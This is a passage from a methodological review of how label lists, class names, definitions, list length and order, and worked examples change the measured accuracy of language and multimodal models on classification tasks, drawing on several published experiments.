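Even at the right level of detail, there are several ways to divide up the same events. In the scheme that He and colleagues used, an activist who announces a hunger strike against the security forces belongs under "threaten", one who carries it out under "protest", and one who ends it after negotiations under "yield". "Hunger strike" would be a reasonable open-ended answer to all three reports, but it leaves out the stage of the action, which decides the class. Listing "threaten", "protest" and "yield" as candidates gives the model a hint that the stage matters.

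The gain in this case does involve recognition, because the model has to find the stage of the action in the text. But the open-ended prompt never asked for the stage, so a low score on that prompt doesn't show that the model couldn't find it. A fairer open-ended prompt would ask what the activist did and whether the action was planned, under way or over.

Class names alone often leave the distinction between classes unclear. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) compares several definitions of "protest". One requires "a large number" of people, another requires three or more, and a third has no size limit. Labor strikes count under one definition but not under another. Halterman and Keith also describe two widely used datasets, one that counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests and one that excludes them. A model could interpret a report correctly and still choose the wrong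 class, because the answer depends on what the codebook's writers decided.

Definitions can supply such decisions. In He and colleagues' experiment, short definitions raised mean macro-F1 for the 15 classes from 0.457 to 0.574, and all four models improved. Adding worked examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. With two classes, the same additions raised it from 0.893 to 0.914, since it is usually clear whether a report describes cooperation or conflict. The richest prompt combined several kinds of help, so its extra gain can't be credited to any one of them.

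The order of a long list also affects the answers, though it carries no information about the classes. Reversing the order of the entries in the richest codebook changed 21.2% of the predictions on 312 reports. Accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625, so comparing accuracy scores would not have revealed the change.

The audit of scanned documents by Larson and Leach includes prompts that separate general knowledge of a class from knowledge of one dataset. One prompt gives only the 16 class names, another adds dictionary definitions, and a third describes what the annotators put in each class. In that dataset, "budget" includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which the word alone doesn't suggest. If the third prompt does better than the second, the model has learned the annotators' habits rather than become better at reading documents.

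Adding a class to the list can also change the right answer for inputs that fit another class's definition, so the model has to compare the options. Halterman and Keith's codebook for political violence in Pakistan has separate classes for assassinations and for assassinations by drone. A model given only the definition of "assassination" could reasonably apply it to a drone strike, because nothing in the prompt would show that a separate class covers drones. Halterman and Keith suspect that this is why asking about one class at a time brought no improvement in their early tests.

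### Ruling classes out

A model can also choose the correct answer by comparing the listed options, without identifying the class. Suppose the shop receives the message "Please reverse this, ref. 88213." A model may be unable to tell what the message is about and might answer "Unclear request" in the open-ended format. With the list, it can reject Delivery and Account because nothing in the message suggests a parcel or a login. If it then picks at random between Billing and Fraud, it has a 50% chance of being right.

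The higher score reflects an easier task, although rejecting two classes still takes some understanding. A researcher can isolate the effect of elimination by changing only the distractors. The correct class, its accepted wording and the level of detail stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the distractors. The pooled reading questions of Eltahir and colleagues, which reduced accuracy most for the weaker models, come close to this design.

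Accuracy from the options alone is weaker evidence that a model eliminates wrong answers. On MMLU, the models Wiegreffe and colleagues tested averaged 30.1% without the question, compared with 25% for uniform guessing. They may have ruled out implausible options, but they may also have favored certain kinds of wording. Correcting for guessing doesn't separate these possibilities.

### Names that attract answers

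Class names are ordinary words, and a model's existing associations with them can affect its answers. In one of the news stories that Halterman and Keith checked by hand, the first sentence contained the word "rally" and Mistral-7B answered "rally", although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. These associations can also lead to correct answers. The first version of *Codebook LLMs* describes how Mistral correctly labeled a manifesto sentence in favor of "peaceful negotiations" as "peace" and a promise to end government corruption as "political corruption". Such answers are scored as correct whether the model applied the definition or only matched a word.

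Halterman and Keith designed two tests to measure how much models rely on label names. In the generic-label test, they replaced each name with a placeholder such as LABEL_1 but kept the definitions. In the swapped-label test, they paired each real name with a different definition and counted an answer as correct if it followed the new pairing. A model that used only the definitions would score the same on both tests as it did with the original codebook. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B both did worse on the reports of violence in Pakistan, which have 12 classes.

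Both models did well when Halterman and Keith copied a definition word for word from the codebook and asked which class it belonged to, but badly when asked to apply a new rule, for example that a class does not apply to documents that mention elephants. The models seemed able to find a passage in the prompt, but often followed what the class name suggested even when the passage contradicted it.

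Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook. Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 of 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.20 with only names and definitions, and 0.29 with names alone. Both shorter prompts also lacked a closing reminder to answer with a label and nothing else, and removing only that reminder from the full codebook lowered F1 by 0.11. Adding definitions to the names surprisingly lowered the score, though this may be specific to that prompt. Short definitions helped a version of Mistral-7B tested by He and colleagues.

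He and colleagues repeated the generic-label test with their 15 classes. Prompts with short definitions had an accuracy of 0.612 with the real names and a weighted F1 of 0.566 with placeholders. For prompts with worked examples but no full definitions, accuracy was 0.454 with the real names and weighted F1 was 0.152 with placeholders. These figures suggest that definitions can provide much of the information the model needs when names are uninformative. However, the original names still appeared in the instructions and in some of the definitions, so the test can't show exactly how much the names contribute. The accuracy and F1 figures also aren't directly comparable.

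Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, replaced the class names in the prompt with single-word synonyms, such as "support" for "agree", and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Their nine datasets concern stance, meaning whether a text supports or opposes a claim or topic, and some have additional classes such as "neutral". For each of their three main models, the best set of names scored more than 0.1 higher than the worst on every dataset.

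The largest difference was on ibmcs, a two-class dataset, where the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 ranged from 0.300 to 0.898 depending on the label names. The dataset's own names, "pro" and "con", scored 0.759. The mean was 0.805 with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so most sets of names did much better than the worst one. Comparing only the best and worst of many sets also exaggerates how much scores typically vary.

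More than 95% of the models' answers used one of the offered words, so Li and colleagues were not mainly measuring parse failures. Some label names led to one-sided answers. When the choices on one dataset were "support", "deny" and "neither", FLAN-T5 tended to answer "support" every time. A model that gives the same answer to every item in a balanced two-class dataset has a macro-F1 of 0.333, so the score of 0.300 on ibmcs may have a similar cause. Such a score reflects a poor choice of label names and doesn't show that the model can't recognize opposition to a claim.

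### When a name is enough

A name can replace a definition only if the model already knows the concept. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tested this with messages from economics experiments. One task was to decide whether a message contained a promise, which is an everyday concept. The other two were to judge how many steps ahead a player was thinking, on a scale from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5, where a label like "level 2" means little to anyone who doesn't know the theory.

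They varied three parts of the prompt independently. The classification instructions were either complete or reduced to one line, and the descriptions of the experiment and of the theory each came in four lengths, from nothing to the full text. (The promise task had no theory.) This gave 8 prompts for promises and 32 for each strategy task. The table compares accuracy in percent for the shortest and the fullest prompts, both without worked examples:

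| Model | Promise: short | Promise: full | Levels 0–3: short | Levels 0–3: full | Levels 0–5: short | Levels 0–5: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 47.4 | 81.3 | 49.6 | 81.0 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 | 64.3 | 52.5 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 | 66.2 | 50.1 | 83.0 | 43.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 | 63.3 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 38.8 | 64.4 |

With the full text, all four models gained at least 15 points on both strategy tasks, but none improved significantly on promises. GPT 5.4, for example, gained 34 points on the shorter strategy scale and 1 point on promises. On the shorter strategy scale, the description of the theory helped considerably when the instructions were one line long, but it made little difference to the two larger models when the instructions were complete.

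The name may not have given the models all the information they could use, even though the gain on promises was small. GPT 5.4 still disagreed with the human annotators on about a quarter of the messages, and worked examples later removed more than half of those errors. Çelebi and Penczynski also scored only messages on which both annotators agreed, which probably excluded many borderline cases, where a definition would matter most.

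Scores can therefore change when an organization replaces a benchmark's class names with its own. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026), a study of small models that choose from a list without generating text, notes that benchmarks usually keep the names the dataset's creators chose, while organizations often use department names, abbreviations or internal codes. Training on several wordings of each label helped with unfamiliar words but not with abbreviations or codes. If the shop called its Billing class "B2", the model would have to learn what belonged there from a definition or from examples.

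## How the length and difficulty of the list change the score

Two candidate lists of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The message about the double charge is much easier to classify when the choices are Billing and Delivery than when they are Billing and Refunds. Longer lists usually contain more close alternatives, so length and difficulty tend to rise together. An experiment has to vary them separately to show which one lowers the score.

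In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues tested five multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on ImageNet, a benchmark that assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, such as "computer keyboard" or "suspension bridge". They used prompts with four options, with all 1,000 classes and with no list.

### From four options to a thousand

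For the multiple-choice test, Kisel and colleagues used 625 images, each from a different class. Every question offered the right class and three distractors, which they chose in one of three ways. Some were random. Others had names close in meaning to the right one, as measured by BERT, an older language model. The third kind came from the mistakes of EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and consisted of classes that it tends to confuse with the right one. The table gives accuracy in percent against ImageNet's original labels:

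| Distractors on the list | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| 3 with similar names | 95.9 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 88.6 |
| 3 that EVA-02 confuses | 90.7 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.9 |
| All 999 | 74.7 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 42.6 |

The first three rows differ only in their distractors. For GPT-4o, confusable distractors lower accuracy by 9 points, and using the full list lowers it by another 16. Guessing explains little of the second drop. Correcting for guessing lowers the score with confusable distractors from 90.7 to 87.5 and leaves the full-list score of 74.7 almost unchanged, so 13 of the 16 points remain.

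Random distractors are easy because they rarely include a wrong class that the model is likely to choose. If an image has one such class among the 999 wrong ones, the chance that three random distractors include it is 3/999, or 0.3%. Random distractors also hide differences between models. GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision score 0.3 points apart with random distractors and 32 points apart with the full list.

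Distractors with similar names do not reliably make a list harder. For "computer keyboard", BERT's nearest names include "typewriter keyboard" and "laptop computer", which are plausible mistakes. For "lens cap", they are "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which Kisel and colleagues consider no harder than random choices. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that distractors with similar names lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL, an earlier model, by only 2.3 points, compared with the 6.2-point drop for Qwen3-VL in the table.

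Recognition is not the only cause of the near-perfect scores in the first row. Kisel and colleagues rechecked ImageNet's labels and found that the original label was wrong for 88 of the 625 images. GPT-4o disagreed with the original labels on only two or three images in a typical run, so it must have chosen the wrong label for at least 85 of those 88. It had no better option, because the distractors never included a correct label. For 36 of the 88 images, exactly one other class was correct. When Kisel and colleagues offered that class alongside the original label and random distractors, GPT-4o chose the correct class about half the time.

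The last row of the table differs from the others in answer format as well as list length. The multiple-choice prompt asked for a letter, while the full-list prompt asked for a class name. With the full list, LLaVA-OneVision gave names that were not on the list for 168 of the 625 images, which didn't happen with four options. The confidence intervals, at most ±0.3 points for the four-option scores above, cover only variation between repeated runs on the same images. A different sample of 625 images could easily change GPT-4o's score of 90.7 by 2 points.

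### Competition from each added class

Part of the decline is what any classifier would show. Suppose a program scores each class separately for a message, without regard to what else is on the list, and answers with the highest-scoring class. For the double charge, it gives Billing a 7, Fraud a 5, Account a 2 and Delivery a 1. If the shop adds a Refunds class that scores 8, a right answer becomes wrong. If Refunds scores 3, nothing changes. A message that the program already got wrong stays wrong, because the class that beat the right one is still on the list. With such a fixed scoring rule, adding a class to which none of the messages belong can lower accuracy or leave it the same, but it can't raise it. (It can raise the F1 of an existing class, by drawing wrong answers away from it and so improving its precision.)

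A language model has no such fixed rule, because it processes the list and the item together. Adding a class can clarify the boundary of another, as with the separate class for drone assassinations in Halterman and Keith's codebook, and so correct a wrong answer. It also makes the prompt longer, which can interfere with unrelated classes.

A conventional classifier that reads no prompt provides a useful comparison. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded how 14 language models clicked, scrolled and paused while they looked up answers on Wikipedia or shopped on Amazon. They then trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to identify which model was browsing. They started with two candidate models and added more, retraining the classifier each time. The corrected columns below apply the correction for guessing to their macro-F1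 scores:

| Candidates | Chance | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, corrected | Amazon | Amazon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.926 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.919 | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.851 | 0.830 | 0.807 | 0.779 |
| 14 | 0.071 | 0.779 | 0.762 | 0.735 | 0.715 |

The correction for guessing is only approximate here because its formula describes accuracy, and macro-F1 can't be split neatly into known and guessed answers. On the Wikipedia tasks, the correction reduces the fall in macro-F1 only from 0.189 to 0.174, so most of the fall comes from real confusion between candidates.

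Even this comparison changes more than the length of the list. Each new candidate adds its own browsing sessions to the test, and the classifier learns new boundaries every time. If the later candidates are harder to recognize, the score falls for that reason too. A cleaner design would keep the test sessions fixed and add only candidates that produced none of them.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) finds a similar decline across published text-classification tasks. It compares Jev, a general model that chooses from a list of class names, with the specialized method from each original paper. Jev reaches a median of 87% of the published score with at most ten possible answers and 61% with a hundred or more. But the number of classes is rarely the main reason Jev does worse. Of the 34 test sets on which it scored below the published method, the researchers attribute the result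 to the size of the list for 4 and to an annotation rule that the class name doesn't reveal for 18. Jev was 92.6% accurate on CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request to a virtual assistant. A long list with clear names can therefore be easier than a short one whose names don't reveal the annotation rules.

### Better without a list

Kisel and colleagues also compared the full list with an open-ended prompt, this time on 31,250 images from the 625 rechecked classes. They scored the full-list answers once by exact matching and once after mapping out-of-list answers to the nearest class with a text encoder, a model that represents a phrase as a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers. All the open-ended answers go through the same kind of mapping, so the 1,000 class names still play a part in that format, but only in the scoring. These are the results in percent,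 again with the original labels:

| Model | Out-of-list answers | Full list | Full list, mapped | No list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma 2 | – | – | – | 37.1 |

GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 do better with the full list, but Qwen3-VL does better without it by 4.9 points and LLaVA-OneVision by 18.6 points. The full list was too long for PaliGemma 2.

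Much of this reversal comes from how out-of-list answers are scored. Mapping them recovers half of LLaVA-OneVision's 18.6 points and more than half of Qwen3-VL's 4.9. Many of these answers were close to valid, with 36% of LLaVA-OneVision's and 27% of Qwen3-VL's using only words from one of the listed names. But the published figures overstate how many answers are mapped correctly. Kisel and colleagues report that 44.5% of LLaVA-OneVision's out-of-list answers were mapped correctly according to their new labels. That includes 572 answers to images that show none of the 1,000 classes, for which they accept any answer. Excluding those images lowers the share from 44.5% to 40% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 34% to 23% for GPT-4o.

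The other half of LLaVA-OneVision's gap probably reflects trouble with the long prompt. Competition from additional classes can't be the cause, since an open-ended prompt doesn't exclude any class. Two smaller tests on the 625 images support this explanation. When the prompt numbered the classes and asked for a number instead of a name, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 7.7%, although every answer was a valid number. When the model received ten images per request instead of one, its accuracy fell to 27.2%. GPT-4o lost 4 points in the first test and nothing in the second. Models that can handle a list of 1,000 names seem to benefit from it, while the list hurts LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy more than it helps.

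Qwen3-VL's reversal is less certain because it depends on the text encoder. Kisel and colleagues tried three encoders, each with the bare class names and with an average over several stock phrases containing the name. Across these six mappings, Qwen3-VL's open-ended accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7%. Only two mappings beat its 63.9% with the full list, and only the best beat the 66.7% with mapping. They chose each model's encoder by its open-ended accuracy on these same images, which slightly favors the open-ended format. LLaVA-OneVision's reversal doesn't depend on this choice, since even its worst open-ended score was 55.7%.

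The choice of mapping may also explain a disagreement with earlier work. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that models always did worse without a list. They used at most 100 classes because older models couldn't read longer prompts. They also accepted an open-ended answer only if its text contained the class name. Kisel and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that strict matching.

### Corrected labels

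The original ImageNet labels give each photograph one class, even if the photograph shows several objects. Kisel and colleagues found more than one valid class in 38% of their images and no valid class in another 4%. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid class, and accepted any answer for images with no valid class.

All five models score higher with the corrected labels. The higher of each model's mapped full-list and open-ended accuracies rises from 76.4% to 82.4% for GPT-4o, from 62.0% to 70.6% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 37.1% to 47.9% for PaliGemma 2. The more lenient rule explains some of this increase but not all of it, because EVA-02 went from 90.1% to 90.0% under the same rule. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's own labels and probably learned some labeling patterns that no longer raise its score under the corrected labels.

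Correcting the labels hardly changes the comparison between formats. LLaVA-OneVision's advantage without the list changes from 18.6 points to 17.8 and Qwen3-VL's from 4.9 to 5.3, while GPT-4o's advantage with the list changes from 4.5 to 3.7. The new labels also show that, on images with one valid class, mapping removes nearly all of Qwen3-VL's advantage without the list, leaving 0.7 points. On images with several valid classes, Qwen3-VL still does 4.9 points better without the list than with the list and mapping.

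These models are no longer current. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and Kisel and colleagues used it instead of GPT-5 because of problems with GPT-5's API. The closest follow-up, from the same group, is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). It extended the relabeling to all 1,000 classes and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images had several valid classes. Multimodal models gained 5 to 6 points from the new labels, while conventional classifiers gained at most 1.2. This confirms the effect of the labels on a larger set, but the reversal between formats still needs replication with newer models. LLaVA-OneVision's large reversal may well be specific to models that handle long prompts badly.

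### Shortening the list

If a long list causes trouble, a natural remedy is to remove the unlikely classes before the model answers. A multiple-choice test does this with the help of the answer key, so the right class is always among the options. In real use nobody has the key, and shortening the list can remove the right class:

accuracy = share of items whose true class stays on the list × accuracy on those items

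Suppose the shop cuts its list to the two likeliest classes for each message, and the right class is still on the list for 90% of the messages. To match the 0.75 accuracy it had with four classes, the model needs an accuracy of 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83, on those messages.

Vandemoortele, Steenwinckel and colleagues (2025), in *From Haystack to Needle*, developed an automatic version called Label Space Reduction, which doesn't use the true labels. A language model first classifies every item using the full list. A small conventional classifier then learns to predict those answers from the items and estimates a probability for each class. The next prompt lists the most likely classes for the item as suggestions, in order of probability, along with the language model's latest answer. The language model answers again, and the classifier retrains on the new answers. After 15 rounds, a majority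 vote over all the answers decides the final label.

The table shows macro-F1 for Llama 3.1 70B on seven datasets. In the fourth column, the classifier ranked the classes without dropping any. In the last column, it kept an average of two classes per item.

| Dataset | Classes | First answer | All classes, ranked | About two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mtop Domain | 11 | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.959 |
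| Massive Scenario | 18 | 0.719 | 0.763 | 0.769 |
| Crime | 37 | 0.765 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
| Massive Intent | 59 | 0.778 | 0.806 | 0.805 |
| DBpedia | 70 | 0.555 | 0.654 | 0.697 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 0.670 | 0.771 | 0.799 |
| Mtop Intent | 102 | 0.633 | 0.670 | 0.683 |

The average gain with two classes is 0.070, but it is 0.033 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models tested. Claude gained more, 0.111, on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia articles. Current models may gain less than either average.

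Ranking the full list without removing any classes gained 0.055 on average, or 79% of the gain from the shortened list. With a fixed scoring rule, the order of the classes would make no difference, but ranking them by probability also gives the model information about the classifier's prediction for each item. Majority voting contributed too, since voting over 15 answers to the ordinary prompt gained 0.016 by itself. The published prompt also includes a general list of categories and adds the shortlist to each item as "suggestions", so it may still have included the names that the classifier dropped. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a hint about the likely classes helps than that a long list lowers the score.

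Vandemoortele and colleagues plot how often the true class stays on the shortened list but don't give the rates as numbers. They report that the classifier ranks rare classes poorly and can drop the true class from the list. The language model then stops predicting that class, and the class can't return in a later round. On Massive Intent, which has many rare classes, the score rose by 0.018 with lists averaging 1.5 classes and by 0.035 with lists averaging ten. On DBpedia, the language model never predicted some classes, so the classifier couldn't learn to suggest them.

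A cruder shortlist can lose most of the correct labels. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), a text encoder shortlisted 32 labels from a list of 100 for each document in EURLEX57K, a set of European Union legal documents that each have several correct labels. The encoder chose the labels closest in meaning to the document, and these included only 31.2% of the correct ones. A model that made no further mistakes would still have a micro-F1, which is F1 calculated from the pooled counts of all classes, of only about 0.47. Vandemoortele and colleagues found that their classifier placed the true class first far more often than ranking by similarity of meaning did.

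The main results come from the items used to train the small classifier. For new items, Vandemoortele and colleagues froze the classifier and had the language model answer once more from the classifier's ranked suggestions. The benefit carried over, with an average gain of 0.063 over the ordinary prompt. Using the frozen classifier alone was riskier and lowered macro-F1 on DBpedia by 0.034.

### The order of the classes

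Reversing the list changed about a fifth of the answers with He and colleagues' codebook, even though a reversed order, unlike a ranking by probability, gives the model no information about the item. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 200 sentences from film reviews, using five classes numbered from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive". They then reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant "very positive", and changed the worked examples in the prompt to match.

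When the models always chose the most probable token, reversing the list changed between 8.5% of answers (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). The reversal changed both the position and the number of every class except "neutral", which stayed in the middle. A model that tends to answer "5" would therefore switch from "very positive" to "very negative", even if the position of a class had no effect on its answers.

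Wang and colleagues attribute all of these changes to the reversal, arguing that the setting removes randomness. That is doubtful for commercial models, because GPT-4o's accuracy still varied a little when Kisel and colleagues ran it 31 times with its randomness setting at zero. A second test by Wang and colleagues is more convincing because it measures the randomness directly. With random sampling turned on, they compared how many answers changed when they repeated the same prompt with how many changed when they reversed the numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave identical answers to the repeated prompt but changed 10.5% of them after the reversal. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 16% and 21%, a difference too small to distinguish from randomness with 200 sentences. The reversal had a clear effect beyond randomness in six of the ten models.

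Wang and colleagues also varied eight features of the prompt, task and model. Reducing the number of classes was the only change that consistently improved both accuracy and stability, and an accuracy score alone may not show the gain in stability. Researchers who need a long list can shuffle it separately for each item so that no class keeps a favorable position throughout the test.

The order of the items being classified can matter even more when a prompt contains several of them. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten images at a time along with the full list of classes. When the ten came from different classes, its accuracy against the original labels was 75.8%. When all ten came from the same class, accuracy rose to 86.0%, because the model often gave the whole batch one label. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 77.0%. A researcher who reads images from a file sorted by class would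 get this increase by accident.

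## What a worked example adds

The shop's third prompt keeps the candidate list and adds one line, the message "My parcel never arrived" with the label Delivery. That line can affect the next answer in five ways, and the list already covers some of them:

| What the example can convey | What the list conveys |
|---|---|
| The form of the answer, such as one word with no explanation | The wording of the names, but not where the reply should stop |
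| A class name | All the names, where one example shows only one |
| The level of detail | The same information |
| The rule that links messages to classes | Only as much as the names or definitions express |
| A bias towards the class shown | Nothing similar, although the order of the list can cause a bias of its own |

The example is most useful for clarifying the rule. A customer whose parcel is lost may want a refund, so the message could belong under Billing. The example shows that the shop files it under Delivery.

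### The fourth prompt

The shop's three prompts can't show how much the list and the example overlap. For that the shop needs a fourth prompt, with the example but no list. Suppose the accuracies are as follows (the right-hand column is invented, like the rest of the shop's results):

| | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| List | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The example adds 0.08 without the list but only 0.02 with it. The difference between the two gains is the interaction:

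interaction = (both − list only) − (example only − neither) = 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06

A negative interaction means that the list and the example partly do the same job. A researcher who added the list first would credit it with 0.15 and the example with 0.02. Adding the example first would give 0.08 for the example and 0.09 for the list. The total is 0.17 either way, and only the full two-by-two design reveals the overlap. (If accuracy is already close to 1, the interaction can also be negative simply because there is little left to gain.)

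The shop should test all four prompts on the same messages with the same label mapping. Because one example shows only one of the four classes, the shop should also repeat the right-hand column with an example from each class. It can then check whether a Delivery example makes the model answer "Delivery" more often, regardless of any change in accuracy.

### Learning which words to use

Examples can greatly raise an open-ended score without improving recognition. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested three small models without instruction training on labeling short descriptions of animals as "dog", "cat", "bird" or "fish". The prompts did not list these labels. Without examples, the right word was the most probable of the four for 80% to 95% of the descriptions, but its average probability was at most 0.002, so exact matching would have given the models a score near zero.

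Eight examples spread over the four classes raised that probability to between 0.33 and 0.82. Accuracy in choosing among the four words hardly changed and was between 78% and 92%. The models could already tell a dog from a fish, and they learned from the examples which kind of word to write.

In an influential 2022 study, Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels barely lowered accuracy, which also suggested that models take the format and the set of labels from examples, but not the rule. Later work has narrowed that conclusion. In Liu's animal test, random labels lowered accuracy to between 45% and 73%. Labels that are wrong in a consistent way have a stronger effect than random ones, probably because they give the model a different rule to follow.

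### The annotation audit

In their November 2026 audit, Mishra and colleagues first measured what correct examples add, then tested consistently wrong labels. They used three political datasets: manifesto sentences (49 classes), US protest reports (5 classes) and reports of violence in Pakistan (12 classes). For each document, they searched thousands of labeled training texts for the ones closest in meaning and put those in the prompt as examples. They used 8 examples for each manifesto sentence, 10 for each protest report and 20 for each violence report.

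The table gives weighted F1 on the test data for the six prompts. "Codebook" means the class names with their definitions and notes. The last prompt uses the two closest examples from each class instead of the closest overall.

| Prompt | Manifestos: Mistral-7B | Manifestos: Llama 3.3 70B | Protests: Mistral-7B | Protests: Llama 3.3 70B | Violence: Mistral-7B | Violence: Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
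| Names only | 0.394 | 0.443 | 0.665 | 0.664 | 0.449 | 0.591 |
| Codebook only | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.658 | 0.652 | 0.548 | 0.704 |
| Examples only | 0.555 | 0.610 | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.778 | 0.805 |
| Names and examples | 0.519 | 0.612 | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.757 | 0.808 |
| Codebook and examples | 0.551 | 0.570 | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Codebook and examples by class | 0.513 | 0.527 | 0.668 | 0.644 | 0.719 | 0.767 |

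Adding examples to the names raised F1 by 0.12 to 0.31 on manifestos and violence, and by 0.03 to 0.04 on protests. Adding the names to the examples changed F1 by −0.036 to +0.004. The largest loss was Mistral's on manifestos, even though the names greatly reduced its invalid answers. Invalid answers don't explain this loss, because Mistral still scored lower with the names (0.511) than without them (0.553) when Mishra and colleagues restricted the output to valid labels.

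These results cover three of the four combinations of label list and examples. No prompt leaves out both, so the interaction between them remains unknown. The examples-only prompt also, in effect, gave the model a shortlist of labels chosen for each sentence. The eight manifesto examples carried about four different labels on average, and the right label was among them for 84% of the sentences.

The similarity of the examples mattered a great deal. With the codebook in the prompt, random examples produced lower scores than the most similar ones in all 12 comparisons. Compared with the codebook alone, random examples raised test F1 on violence by 0.087 for Mistral and 0.028 for Llama. They made almost no difference on manifestos and lowered F1 on protests by about 0.04 for both models.

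Much of the gain didn't require a language model. Mishra and colleagues also tested a simple vote, which gave each document the most common label among its retrieved examples. On manifestos, adding the examples to the codebook raised Mistral's F1 from 0.404 to 0.551, and the vote scored 0.515, recovering 75% of that gain. Across the development and test data, the vote recovered 74% to 75% of Mistral's gain on manifestos and 88% to 93% on violence. On protests, the gain was too small to calculate a meaningful percentage.

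The language model, Mistral, helped when the examples disagreed. In the quarter of manifesto sentences where the two leading labels had the most equal support, Mistral was 47.6% accurate and the vote was 28.9% accurate. When all eight examples had the same label, the vote was more accurate, at 93.8% compared with Mistral's 83.1%.

In one sentence, the Welsh party Plaid Cymru says that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. All eight examples retrieved for this sentence mention the party, but only the fourth has the right label, "market regulation". Mistral answered "economic growth", the label of the closest example. Excluding examples from the same manifesto lowered Mistral's F1 from 0.551 to 0.483, so a researcher with a new manifesto should expect a smaller gain from retrieved examples.

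Replacing the codebook with examples also raised macro-F1 by between 0.11 and 0.27 on the manifestos and violence datasets. On protests, macro-F1 rose from 0.437 to 0.472 for Mistral but fell from 0.480 to 0.451 for Llama. Using both the codebook and the examples gave lower scores on protests than the codebook alone, 0.430 for Mistral and 0.411 for Llama, as it had on the development data.

### Definitions and examples in conflict

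Mishra and colleagues also ran a version of Halterman and Keith's swapped-label test, with ten rearrangements of the definitions, no examples and 1,000 documents from each dataset. Mistral's answers matched the new definitions for 3% of manifesto sentences, 11% of protest reports and 13% of violence reports, and the original labels for 30%, 56% and 21%. Most of the other answers were valid labels that matched neither, so the rearrangement confused the model as well as showing that it relied on label names.

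Fine-tuning (further training) on the original labels made both tested models stick to those labels more often, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It clearly increased how often a model followed the new definitions in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 2 points.

Examples had more influence. The researchers exchanged two labels on the examples, such as "protest" and "rally", and left the texts alone. The table shows how many of the documents that a model had previously put in either class moved to the other one:

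| Model and prompt | Manifestos | Protests | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, examples only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, codebook and examples | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, examples only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, codebook and examples | 9% | 20% | 79% |

The original codebook protected Llama well on manifestos but hardly at all on violence, where the prompt also contained the most examples.

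Examples can teach a rule that contradicts the class names. When every definition had a new name but the examples kept the old labels, Mistral's F1 under the new scheme was at most 0.025. Relabeling the examples to match the definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70.

These results don't show what a single fixed example would do. In the closest test, Mistral was given the codebook and three retrieved examples and scored 0.549 on manifestos, nearly the same as with eight examples. A single example chosen in advance would usually be much less similar to the document being classified than retrieved examples are.

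### One example for each survey category

Von der Heyde and colleagues kept the list in every prompt, so their study of German survey answers measures what examples add to it. They gave the models the 22 category names alone, the names with descriptions, or the names with one example answer per category. Accuracy on the 5,072 answers was as follows:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral NeMo |
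|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Names and descriptions | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Names and examples | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

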